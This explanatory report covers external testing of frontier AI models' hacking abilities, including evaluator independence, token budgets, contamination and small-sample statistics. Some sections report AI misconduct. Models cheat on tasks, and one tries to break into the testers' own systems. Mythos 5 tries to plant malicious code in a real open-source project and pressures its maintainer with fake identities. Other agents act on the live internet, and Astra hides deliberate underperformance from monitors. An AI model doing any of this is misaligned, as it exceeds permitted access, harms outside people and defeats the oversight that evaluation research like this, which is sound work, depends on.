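The Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat referred to "outside expert assessments", which probably gave some readers of the first statement the wrong idea that outside experts had already assessed the model. OpenAI's post does not contain the word "outside". Reuters may have had the information from another source, but in the post OpenAI describes such testing as a future step, saying it "will work with" government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

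Verb tenses are therefore one useful clue. Another is whether the developer names the experts' organisation, since a company that has hired a respected outside laboratory has good reason to name it. The best evidence is a report published by the outside body itself, as Irregular did for Astra. Irregular praised OpenAI's commitment to testing, but it also wrote that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which a company promoting its own model might have preferred to leave out.

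An outsider's opinion is weaker evidence when the developer chooses what to quote. In an update on Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic quoted the security company XBOW calling the model a "significant step up over all existing models". XBOW may well be right, but Anthropic chose which partners and sentences to quote, and a partner with a lukewarm opinion would have been less likely to appear.

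Contractors' independence is the hardest to judge. They count as outside experts and have professional reputations to protect, but they work to the developer's instructions, and the developer normally decides whether anyone else sees their findings. The 89% agreement on severity comes from contractors. It would be more convincing if the software's maintainers had produced a similar figure.

### Payment and choice of tester

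OpenAI says it uses outside testers partly to protect against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one expects. Testers whom the company picks and pays can do this quite well, because they bring different methods and neither side wants to publish a mistake. It is less clear whether they would press a finding that could delay a profitable release.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how external evaluation goes wrong. In many early AI audits described as external, the developer chose the auditor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto negative results. These conditions can also affect the choice of method, because an auditor on a short contract will prefer quick tests that produce numbers. The paper compares the problem to the well-documented conflicts of interest in financial auditing. The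 remedies it collects include paying evaluators from a common fund, having a regulator keep a list of auditors and rotate them between companies, and giving evaluators a legal right to publish critical findings.

Refusing payment is a simpler but partial remedy. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which this nonprofit laboratory will work inside OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026. Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. But OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Even an unpaid evaluator has some reason to stay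 on good terms with the company if it hopes for better access next year.

Developers have a practical argument for restricting who tests their unreleased models. It would be reckless to give any self-described evaluator access to a model that can attack well-protected systems. Few organisations have the expertise, computers and security to do the work. Ziosi and colleagues treat this concentration as a problem for independence in itself, and it would remain one even if a regulator chose the evaluators.

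### Which version, what records and how long

An evaluator can only report on the model it receives. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Having both helps because a finding about an early checkpoint may no longer hold for the finished model.

Whether a model refuses requests matters as much as which checkpoint is tested, because a model trained to decline dangerous requests may score badly on a hacking test by refusing the task. For Astra's biology tests, OpenAI gave the nonprofit SecureBio a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, along with a standard pre-release checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. SecureBio's results specify which version produced each score. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects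 inability or refusal.

Testers may also need to see more than the model's answers. Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that tests limited to a model's outputs miss risks that deeper access would reveal. AISI had a similar problem when testing Astra. It wanted to use summaries of the model's reasoning to monitor cyber tests, but up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated attacks. Deeper access also creates another place from which the model's inner workings could be stolen.

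METR and another group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in using data from OpenAI. In September 2026, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask why it had provided data from only a limited period, and whether the investigators had had unrestricted access to the logs for the whole episode. The letter made no findings, but its questions point to a weakness in this kind of investigation. Even an honest investigator can miss something if the company chooses which dates the data covers.

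Time is often what limits outside experts most. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, according to Gooding. It saw little misbehaviour, but Astra frequently showed signs of knowing that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. AISI also reported limited time for its study of how easily people can monitor Astra, and could not finish the part in which the model acts as an agent.

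In OpenAI's own browser trial, the model worked for 41 hours. That would take up more than half of a three-day testing window, not counting the time needed to set up the target and check the result. A tester with three days could run such a trial once, or perhaps several in parallel with enough staff and computing power. If the build turned out to be the wrong one, as OpenAI's did, there might not be time to start again. When an outside tester finds nothing in a few days, the result is therefore much weaker evidence than the same result from a team that had a month.

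Longer arrangements are starting to appear. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would place staff inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo and Transluce will study the alignment of models and the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Neither will measure hacking ability, but the terms show what outside evaluators can currently negotiate.

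OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he would give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this, and Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes a milder view. He welcomes the pilot, since the partners are credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it, but argues that it does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because six weeks inside the company is much better than three days outside it but still falls short of what Altman promised.

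### Who controls the text

Evaluators may find something important and still be unable to publish it. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see the text before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

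The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. For preliminary findings, this is the more important restriction, because it can prevent a public second opinion when readers most need one. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Astra was not yet available to the public. An outside team working under Transluce's terms could not have publicly confirmed or disputed that statement until OpenAI released the model almost four weeks later.

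OpenAI agreed that Transluce could state publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo negotiated a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Readers still don't get the missing evidence, but they know it is missing and can trust the conclusions less if the gaps are large.

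These restrictions are separate from the secrecy around unpatched flaws. Irregular and OpenAI both leave out technical details of what Astra found, and even a more independent tester would have to do the same until most users had installed a fix. A developer could make its secrecy more credible by promising to name the affected products by a certain date, or by letting an outside specialist examine the details in confidence and publish a short verdict.

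### What the law requires

Current rules give outside testers less of a role than the public statements might suggest. The strongest requirement is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which, as Ziosi and colleagues note, requires independent external assessors under specified conditions. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its most capable models for systemic risks, including cyber attacks. It can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

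Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but does not require outsiders to do it. The exception for companies that search for outside evaluators and find none is understandable, because there are so few, but a company could exploit it by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

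California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to involve any, so a developer that used only its own staff would seem to comply by saying so. The disclosure still helps readers tell whether a company's experts are its own staff or outsiders.

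The US executive order of 2 June 2026 concerns testing by the government, which is independent in a different way because officials don't depend on a developer's fees or goodwill. But the order's framework is voluntary and its measurements are classified, so the public gets little to read. The order also doesn't require developers to hire private testers. The government may therefore know a great deal about a model while the public still relies on the company's summary.

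None of the three sets of rules gives outside evaluators a general right to publish critical findings before a model's release. Whether they can do so depends on their contracts with developers, who usually have more bargaining power.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on people inside the company, who know which logs exist and which results looked strange. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and one of the cases directly involved contact with an evaluator.

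ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details of the violations.

The researchers reject this explanation. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models. According to a letter the three posted, he carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired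 them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a real confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. A company with dangerous models and valuable secrets needs such rules, and an invitation to METR would not have given employees permission to share every document. But OpenAI has not published the rule or described the breach, so other employees can't easily tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe to have. The cautious choice is to volunteer less, and an evaluator with only a few days or weeks would have trouble noticing what it had not been told.

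In their letter, the three wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement at the company, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. OpenAI announced its pilot with METR and the three other organisations about five weeks later.

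## Why do results change while testing continues?

An evaluator who gets a few days with a new model often publishes a figure that later testing changes. The developer may have trained the model further in the meantime, or the testers may have given it a bigger budget, switched to better software or found a fault in the test. Most of these changes raise scores, so early results tend to be too low. The main exception is contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, which can make an early result much too high.

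### A newer version of the same model

The results of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's two cyber ranges changed a lot during the spring of 2026, although the model's name stayed the same. The first checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished Cooling Tower. About a month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck may account for some of the improvement, but results improved on both ranges.

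Early checkpoints usually score lower than the released model, because developers keep training a model to complete tasks until they release it. Occasionally they score higher, because the model may lose some skills as it gains others, or may learn during late training to refuse requests it used to carry out. Even a full generation later, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

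Anyone comparing figures therefore needs to check which checkpoint each one describes. The newer checkpoint also went to Anthropic's partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, so AISI's first figures understated the capabilities of the model those companies ended up using. The model's name doesn't identify the checkpoint. McFadyen and colleagues list the model as "Mythos Preview", released in April 2026, and explain in their methods section that they used the newer checkpoint, so someone who copied a score from one of their charts could easily attribute it to the older one.

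### The token budget

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write in one attempt, including its own reasoning. AISI uses three budgets for different purposes:

| Tokens per attempt | Where AISI uses this budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | Time horizons and easier capture-the-flag tasks | The best models have an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours |
| 50 million | Practitioner and expert capture-the-flag tasks | The same horizon rises to roughly 14 hours |
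| 100 million | Simulated networks | Scores were still rising when the attempts ended |

The budget makes such a large difference because long tasks need a lot of tokens. For each task, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt with the time a skilled person would need, and found that token use rises roughly in proportion to that time. An agent needs thousands of tokens for something a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A tight cap therefore makes the longest tasks impossible first. No model completed the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5 million cap, even the newer Mythos Preview would probably have failed every time.

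AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Gaining another 5.4 points would require a budget of 100 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that would require 200 million. A developer that had set a capability threshold at 20% would conclude that the model was well below it after the 2-million-token test, but above it after the 50-million-token test.

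This pattern helps explain why scores on The Last Ones were still rising at 100 million tokens. A model that is hacking gets feedback on whether each exploit worked, so it can use extra tokens to try another route. Extra tokens help less on tasks without such feedback. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. When scores are still rising at the end of a test, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

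A single attempt costs too little to explain why budgets stay small. At 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500. But the total cost grows with every extra model, task and repeat, and long attempts take time that an early tester may not have.

Some of the extra spending is also wasted. Irregular calculates cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. This figure falls at first as a bigger budget lets more attempts finish, then rises as the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An evaluator can choose an economical budget by finding where cost per success is lowest, though a model may still solve a few more tasks with a larger budget.

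AISI still keeps the 2.5 million cap for time horizons. If it gave each new model a bigger budget, readers couldn't tell how much of an improvement came from the model and how much from the budget.

However, the low token cap makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same adjustment applied to AISI's estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

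The best budget for a test depends on which attackers the tester is worried about. McFadyen and colleagues point out that high-budget results show what well-resourced groups could achieve, while low-budget results show what people with less money could do. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one at which a model stops reaching harder tasks.

### Agents that give up too early

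A large budget doesn't help if the agent stops before using it. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) gave two open-weight models up to 2,000 turns on each ExploitBench task. Under the benchmark's original rules, an attempt ends when the model replies without using a tool, usually to say that it has finished or can't get any further. More than nine in ten attempts ended this way before reaching the turn limit.

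The models often stopped too early. Kang and colleagues tested a model called MiMo-V2.6-Pro in three set-ups on the 21 flaws for which Mythos Preview had achieved arbitrary code execution. It scored 32.4% under the original rules. It scored 53.3% when the software told it to keep going and had it summarise its work whenever the record got too long. It scored 67.0% when the software also restarted it from a summary whenever it kept trying to stop, and told it to record any claim that something was impossible as unproven. An evaluator who used only the original rules would have reported less than half the score the model achieved in the best set-up.

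It seems sensible to record a model's claims that a capability is impossible as unproven, because some attempts succeeded after the model had made such a claim. When MiMo declared a particular capability impossible in a summary, it later achieved that capability 13.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% in attempts without such a declaration. The difference doesn't prove that the declarations caused failures, since a model that is already stuck is more likely to make one.

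MiMo's 67.0% is higher than the 58.6% that Kang and colleagues calculated for GPT-5.5 from Lee and Brumley's data. But GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns, so the difference is weak evidence that MiMo is better at hacking.

Extra turns also bring diminishing returns. With ordinary summaries, the other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained an average of 1.57 capability flags between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Lee and Brumley doubted that their 300-turn limit explained why weaker models failed, and these results suggest they were partly right. Extending an attempt soon adds little on its own, though better software can get more out of the extra turns.

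### Agent software, tools and refusals

Lee and Brumley also tested how much the agent software matters. In their plain set-up, GPT-5.5 came close to success on one of the 41 flaws, where it could redirect the processor but could not run its own code. With OpenAI's own command-line software, it could run its own code on that flaw too. No other publicly available model got that far in any set-up. Coaching partway through an attempt helped some models and hurt others.

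Results also depend on what the model can access. In tests by the security company XBOW, Mythos Preview did worse without a running copy of the target software than without its source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code, The Decoder reported. A tester who provides only source code may therefore underestimate the model's abilities.

Testers deal with this problem in different ways. AISI uses one simple agent for its time horizons, which makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the success rate of whichever agent software did best on its main suite. This better shows what a determined attacker could get out of a model, but the highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck, so it may be slightly too high.

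Refusals and classifiers, which are separate filters that developers add to block suspicious activity, can also make a result too low. On one biology test, for example, Astra scored 48%, or 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals.

For this reason, AISI has developers' classifiers switched off when it wants to measure a model's full ability, and OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench without its production safeguards. The version of Astra that OpenAI released in September refuses to write even a demonstration exploit, so it would presumably do badly on the same test. Its low score would fairly reflect what an ordinary user could get from it but would understate what the model can do. If an early tester has only the restricted version and a later one has the unrestricted version, the score may rise sharply without any change in the model's skill.

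### Contamination and the newer ExploitBench

Contamination can make an early score too high. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports that the model scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, and warns that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra had the description of a flaw and the patch that fixed it but failed to produce a working exploit. It then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and used that to run its own code.

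This was a real break-in, and an attacker could do the same to an outdated browser. But ExploitBench is meant to measure whether a model can develop an exploit for the flaw it is given, and in this case Astra couldn't. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of exploit development, which uses an AI judge to confirm that the model exploited the intended flaw and gives no credit for partial progress.

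OpenAI then built an internal version of ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. In the text of the system card, OpenAI wrote only that Astra had "much higher" code-execution rates than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 39.0% on the internal version and 100% on the public one, while Sol scored 5.5% and 78.5%.

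Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole 61-point drop, because the two scores seem to measure different things. On the public version, OpenAI combines five attempts at each flaw and gives partial credit for intermediate steps. It describes the newer results by how often the model achieved code execution.

The numbers fit that description. A success rate over ten attempts at each of the 20 flaws would work for both models, with 78 successes out of 200 for Astra and 11 for Sol. Astra's 39.0% can't be the share of flaws it exploited at least once, because that would be a multiple of 5%. It also can't be a partial-credit score with 16 flags for each flaw, because the nearest possible values are 38.8% and 39.1%.

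This difference in scoring could account for much of the drop. If Astra had a 39% chance of success on every attempt, whichever flaw it faced, it would exploit a given flaw at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time (1 − 0.61⁵). If it instead always exploited the same 39% of flaws and never the rest, extra attempts would not help, and only partial credit would raise its score. Astra's real results are probably between these extremes, so its score under the public version's rules could be anywhere from a little above 39% to over 90%.

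The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, since Google keeps strengthening V8. Older versions of V8 contain more flaws that have since become public, so a model that remembers them can try those when it fails at the assigned one. During the newer test, Astra found and used two zero-days in its attacks.

Sol's score fell by 73 points, even more than Astra's. Sol may have seen the older flaws in training too, so this doesn't rule out contamination, but it suggests that the drop isn't due only to something specific to Astra. A clearer test would score both versions the same way and have human experts judge whether the two sets of flaws are equally difficult.

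The evidence that Astra is much better than Sol is stronger than the evidence for any particular score. Astra's lead is proportionally larger on the newer flaws, where its score is about seven times Sol's. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what compiled programs do, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and Sol solved 55.9%. The test's designers wrote the programs privately so that models could not have seen them in training. Contamination probably inflated Astra's 100% score, but it is unlikely to explain Astra's lead over Sol.

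### Faults and shortcuts

Contamination is only one of the ways a test can misstate a model's ability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Test questions leak into training data and raise scores, while a capable agent may fail because it reaches a usage limit or can't operate a badly designed button.

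Set-up faults can also make a model look more or less capable than it is. The under-protected browser build in OpenAI's trial made Astra's first success look more impressive than it was. AISI, on the other hand, accidentally made one task impossible to complete as intended. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how one model kept trying anyway, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own testing systems. A success rate can't reveal faults like this, as AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out, so somebody has to read what the model did.

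Reading the records also helps testers catch cheating, which makes the score too high if it works and nobody notices. Every model that AISI checked sometimes broke the rules of a task, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a machine that wasn't the target. The share of attempts with detected cheating ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

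AISI reviews records by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. But it says this review delays results, and that pressure to move quickly could make thorough checks difficult. A preliminary score may therefore fall once the testers finish checking how the model got it.

A result could also be too low because the model recognised the test or deliberately underperformed. OpenAI found that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from its monitors when pushed to do so.

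### Tests that stop for safety

Testing sometimes has to stop before it produces an answer. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. In 10 of 122 attempts at a cyber task, agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. On 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and "the work that remains".

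Irregular paused some evaluations too, after a mistake in the set-up gave models access to the public internet. OpenAI reported that the fictional target in one task happened to share its name with a real domain, and that a model broke into the real website.

AISI's tests stopped ten days before OpenAI first said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Outside evidence would have been especially useful then, but the institute had good reason to fix its own systems before putting another powerful hacking model in them.

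The new precautions may also affect later scores. AISI had given agents open internet access partly because a capable human attacker would have it. It is now adding finer controls to its ranges, which could keep a model from finding a tool or information it needs. A somewhat lower score after the change would therefore be weak evidence that a newer model is less capable.

### Two figures that are hard to reconcile

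Two of AISI's published results changed for less clear reasons. Its first report on Mythos Preview gave the model a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and 50 million tokens per attempt. A later comparison put the figure at 68.6%. The newer checkpoint is unlikely to have caused the drop, since it did better on the simulated networks. AISI may have changed which tasks it used or rerun them.

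Mythos Preview's drop from 73% to 68.6% could reflect only five fewer successful attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Those two figures and Mythos Preview's 68.6% all fit a total of 105 attempts, such as 21 tasks with five attempts each. If the original 73% also came from 105 attempts, Mythos Preview went from 77 successes to 72, a difference that chance could easily produce.

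GPT-5.5's results on The Last Ones also changed. The Decoder first reported 2 full solves in 10 attempts, and within weeks AISI reported 3 in 10, a difference of one success. AISI may have tested a different version, since The Decoder calls the model "GPT-5.5-Cyber" when describing the later chart, although AISI's own text uses only the name "GPT-5.5". Or AISI may have run new attempts with the same model.

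## How much can ten attempts show?

A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be luck. The jump from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 that AISI reported between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview is harder to judge. Whether luck could explain it depends on how much a score from ten attempts can differ from the model's underlying success rate, the share of attempts it would complete if the test were repeated thousands of times.

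### The range around one count

A 95% confidence interval contains the underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For a model that succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the model's underlying rate were about 65%, it would have only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer successes, and if the rate were about 7%, it would have only a 2.5% chance of three or more.

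The calculation for 1 success in 10 uses the chance of ten failures, which is (1 − p)¹⁰ if the underlying success rate is p.

- Lower end: the chance of at least one success must be 2.5%, so (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.975 and p is about 0.3%.
- Upper end: the chance of no success or exactly one must be 2.5%, so (1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025 and p is about 45%.

Here are the intervals for some published results on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network:

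| Full solves | Model | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Kimi K3 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | First Mythos Preview checkpoint; GPT-5.5 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | 26% to 88% |

A model that failed all ten attempts could still have an underlying rate as high as 31%, because 0.69¹⁰ is about 2.5%.

The exact method's intervals tend to be slightly too wide. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, prefer the Wilson interval, which gives 11% to 60% for 3 of 10. Either is much better than the usual textbook formula, which gives an interval of zero width for 0 of 10, wrongly implying that the model can never succeed. In D'Oro and colleagues' simulation with three attempts per task, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 25% of the time.

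In its chart of steps completed on The Last Ones, AISI shades the range between each model's worst and best attempts. Adding attempts can widen this range but never narrow it, unlike a confidence interval, which usually narrows with more attempts.

### Comparing 3 of 10 with 6 of 10

Suppose that the two Mythos Preview checkpoints were equally good, and luck alone decided which 9 of their 20 combined attempts succeeded. There are 167,960 ways to choose 9 attempts out of 20. The older checkpoint gets exactly three of the successes in 25,200 of them, two in 5,400, one in 450 and none in 10. It therefore gets three or fewer in 31,060 of them, or 18.5%. A gap at least this large in favor of the older checkpoint is equally likely, so the chance of one in either direction is 37%.

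This is Fisher's exact test, and 0.37 is its p-value. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant only when the p-value is below 0.05. These counts alone therefore don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better, but they also don't show that the two are equally good. With so few attempts, only a very large difference would be significant. After a first result of 3 in 10, the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 in 10 (p = 0.02), since 8 in 10 gives p = 0.07.

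Ten attempts can reveal a very large gap between models. According to CAISI, the two most reliable models on this network solved it 6 and 7 times in 10. Kimi K3 solved it once, which gives a p-value of 0.02 when compared with the model that solved it 7 times and 0.06 when compared with the one that solved it 6 times.

More attempts would be the simplest way to settle the Mythos Preview question. If the two checkpoints kept succeeding 30% and 60% of the time, 20 attempts each would give a p-value of 0.11, and 30 each would give 0.04.

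The newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, solving it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one never did. If the older one also had ten attempts, the chance that all three successes would go to the newer one by luck is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, or 10.5%, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.21. Neither range's results are convincing alone, but an exact test that combines them while keeping their attempts separate gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the case for a real improvement is fairly good but not overwhelming.

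AISI could also learn more from the attempts it already has by comparing where each one stopped. If the older checkpoint kept getting stuck at the same step and the newer one passed it every time, that would be much better evidence than the count of full solves.

### What zero successes can rule out

Kimi K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading models managed it on 20 on average. To see what the zero rules out, suppose that K3 had the same chance p of success on every flaw and that the attempts were independent, meaning that the result of one had no effect on the others. The chance of 41 failures is (1 − p)⁴¹. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

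(1 − p)⁴¹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) = 0.070, or about 7%.

This limit is one-sided because a result of zero leaves no lower limit to estimate. The 31% for 0 of 10 comes from the two-sided convention, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end and would give 8.6% here.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. When a model fails all n attempts, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, in this case 3/41 or 7.3%. This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. With only ten attempts the shortcut is less accurate, giving 30% when the exact one-sided limit is 26%.

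The 7% limit on the average success rate holds even though some flaws are harder than others. For any given average, 41 straight failures are most likely when every flaw has the same success rate, so unequal difficulty makes the limit more conservative.

A more serious problem is that the limit assumes the failures were independent. A single cause, such as badly chosen agent software, could make a model fail on every flaw, and the 41 failures would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to 41.

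The 7% limit also applies only to these 41 flaws. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AI tests in general. As NIST's *New Report* summarises it, benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the broader universe of similar questions. Statistical methods can estimate the second from the first if the questions are something like a random sample. The ExploitBench flaws are all in one JavaScript engine, and the benchmark's designers chose them rather than drawing them at random from the flaws an attacker might meet, so there is no good reason to think that 7% is also the limit for flaws in, say, a mail server.

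Even for the 41 flaws, 7% is a limit only on the average success rate. An average of 7% would allow almost three successes per run through the set, and an attacker might need only one. K3 could have a 90% chance of exploiting one particular flaw and no chance with the other 40, and still score zero in one run out of ten.

### One try or many

If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, its chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A headline giving the average success rate (10%) would leave a very different impression of the model from one giving the best-of-ten rate (65%).

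Some published scores already reflect the best of several attempts. *BountyBench* (2025), which tests agents on real software flaws, counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds within three attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would score about 27% (1 − 0.9³).

AISI sometimes requires more than one success. In its study of token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, to exclude lucky one-offs. A task that a model solves 10% of the time would meet this standard only 8% of the time. The standard is sensible for tracking which tasks models can do reliably, but it would miss many abilities that a patient attacker could use.

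The relevant figure depends on the consequences of failure for the attacker. Someone developing a browser exploit can run the model against their own copy of the browser, where nobody sees the failures. Retrying mainly takes computing time, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success. An intruder in a closely monitored hospital network may get only one try, with a 10% chance of success, because the hospital could cut off access after the first alarm.

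Most real attacks are probably somewhere in between. If defenders catch the attacker after half of all failures, the chance of success is 10% on the first try, 4.5% on the second (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1), 2% on the third and so on, for a total of 18% over ten tries. If they catch the attacker after only one failure in ten, the total is 46%. Neither of AISI's ranges penalises a model for setting off alarms, so we can't tell from the published results which figure is closest.

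D'Oro and colleagues make a related objection to best-of-several scores for agents that operate software. Researchers devised these scores for code generation, where discarding a bad program leaves the problem unchanged. An agent's failed attempt may change the system it is working on. An attacker can't reset a victim's network between attempts, as testers can with a simulated one.

Best-case figures also need more data to estimate precisely. *Don't Pass@k* recommends ranking models by their average success rate, with an interval, because those rankings stabilize after far fewer attempts. For a model with 1 success in 10, the interval of 0.3% to 45% implies a 2.5% to 99.7% chance of at least one success in ten more tries. A single success shows that the attack is possible but gives almost no idea of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

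### Variation between tasks and between runs

A score on a suite of tasks varies for two reasons. The model may do better or worse on another run of the same task, and the suite might have contained easier or harder tasks.

In a hypothetical test, a model attempts each of 20 tasks five times. It solves ten of the tasks every time and the other ten never, so it succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts. A tester who treats these attempts as 100 coin flips gets a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about 10 percentage points. But the second to fifth attempts at each task always match the first, so for predicting performance on similar tasks there are really only 20 observations, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 22 points. For predicting only the score on a rerun of the same 20 tasks, the margin is close to zero.

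AISI handles both kinds of variation in its time horizons with a hierarchical bootstrap. In general, this method works as follows:

1. Draw tasks at random from the suite until there are as many as in the original. The same task can come up more than once, and some won't come up at all.
2. For each task drawn, draw from its recorded runs in the same way.
3. Recalculate the result from this artificial data set.
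4. Repeat many times (AISI does it 1,000 times) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

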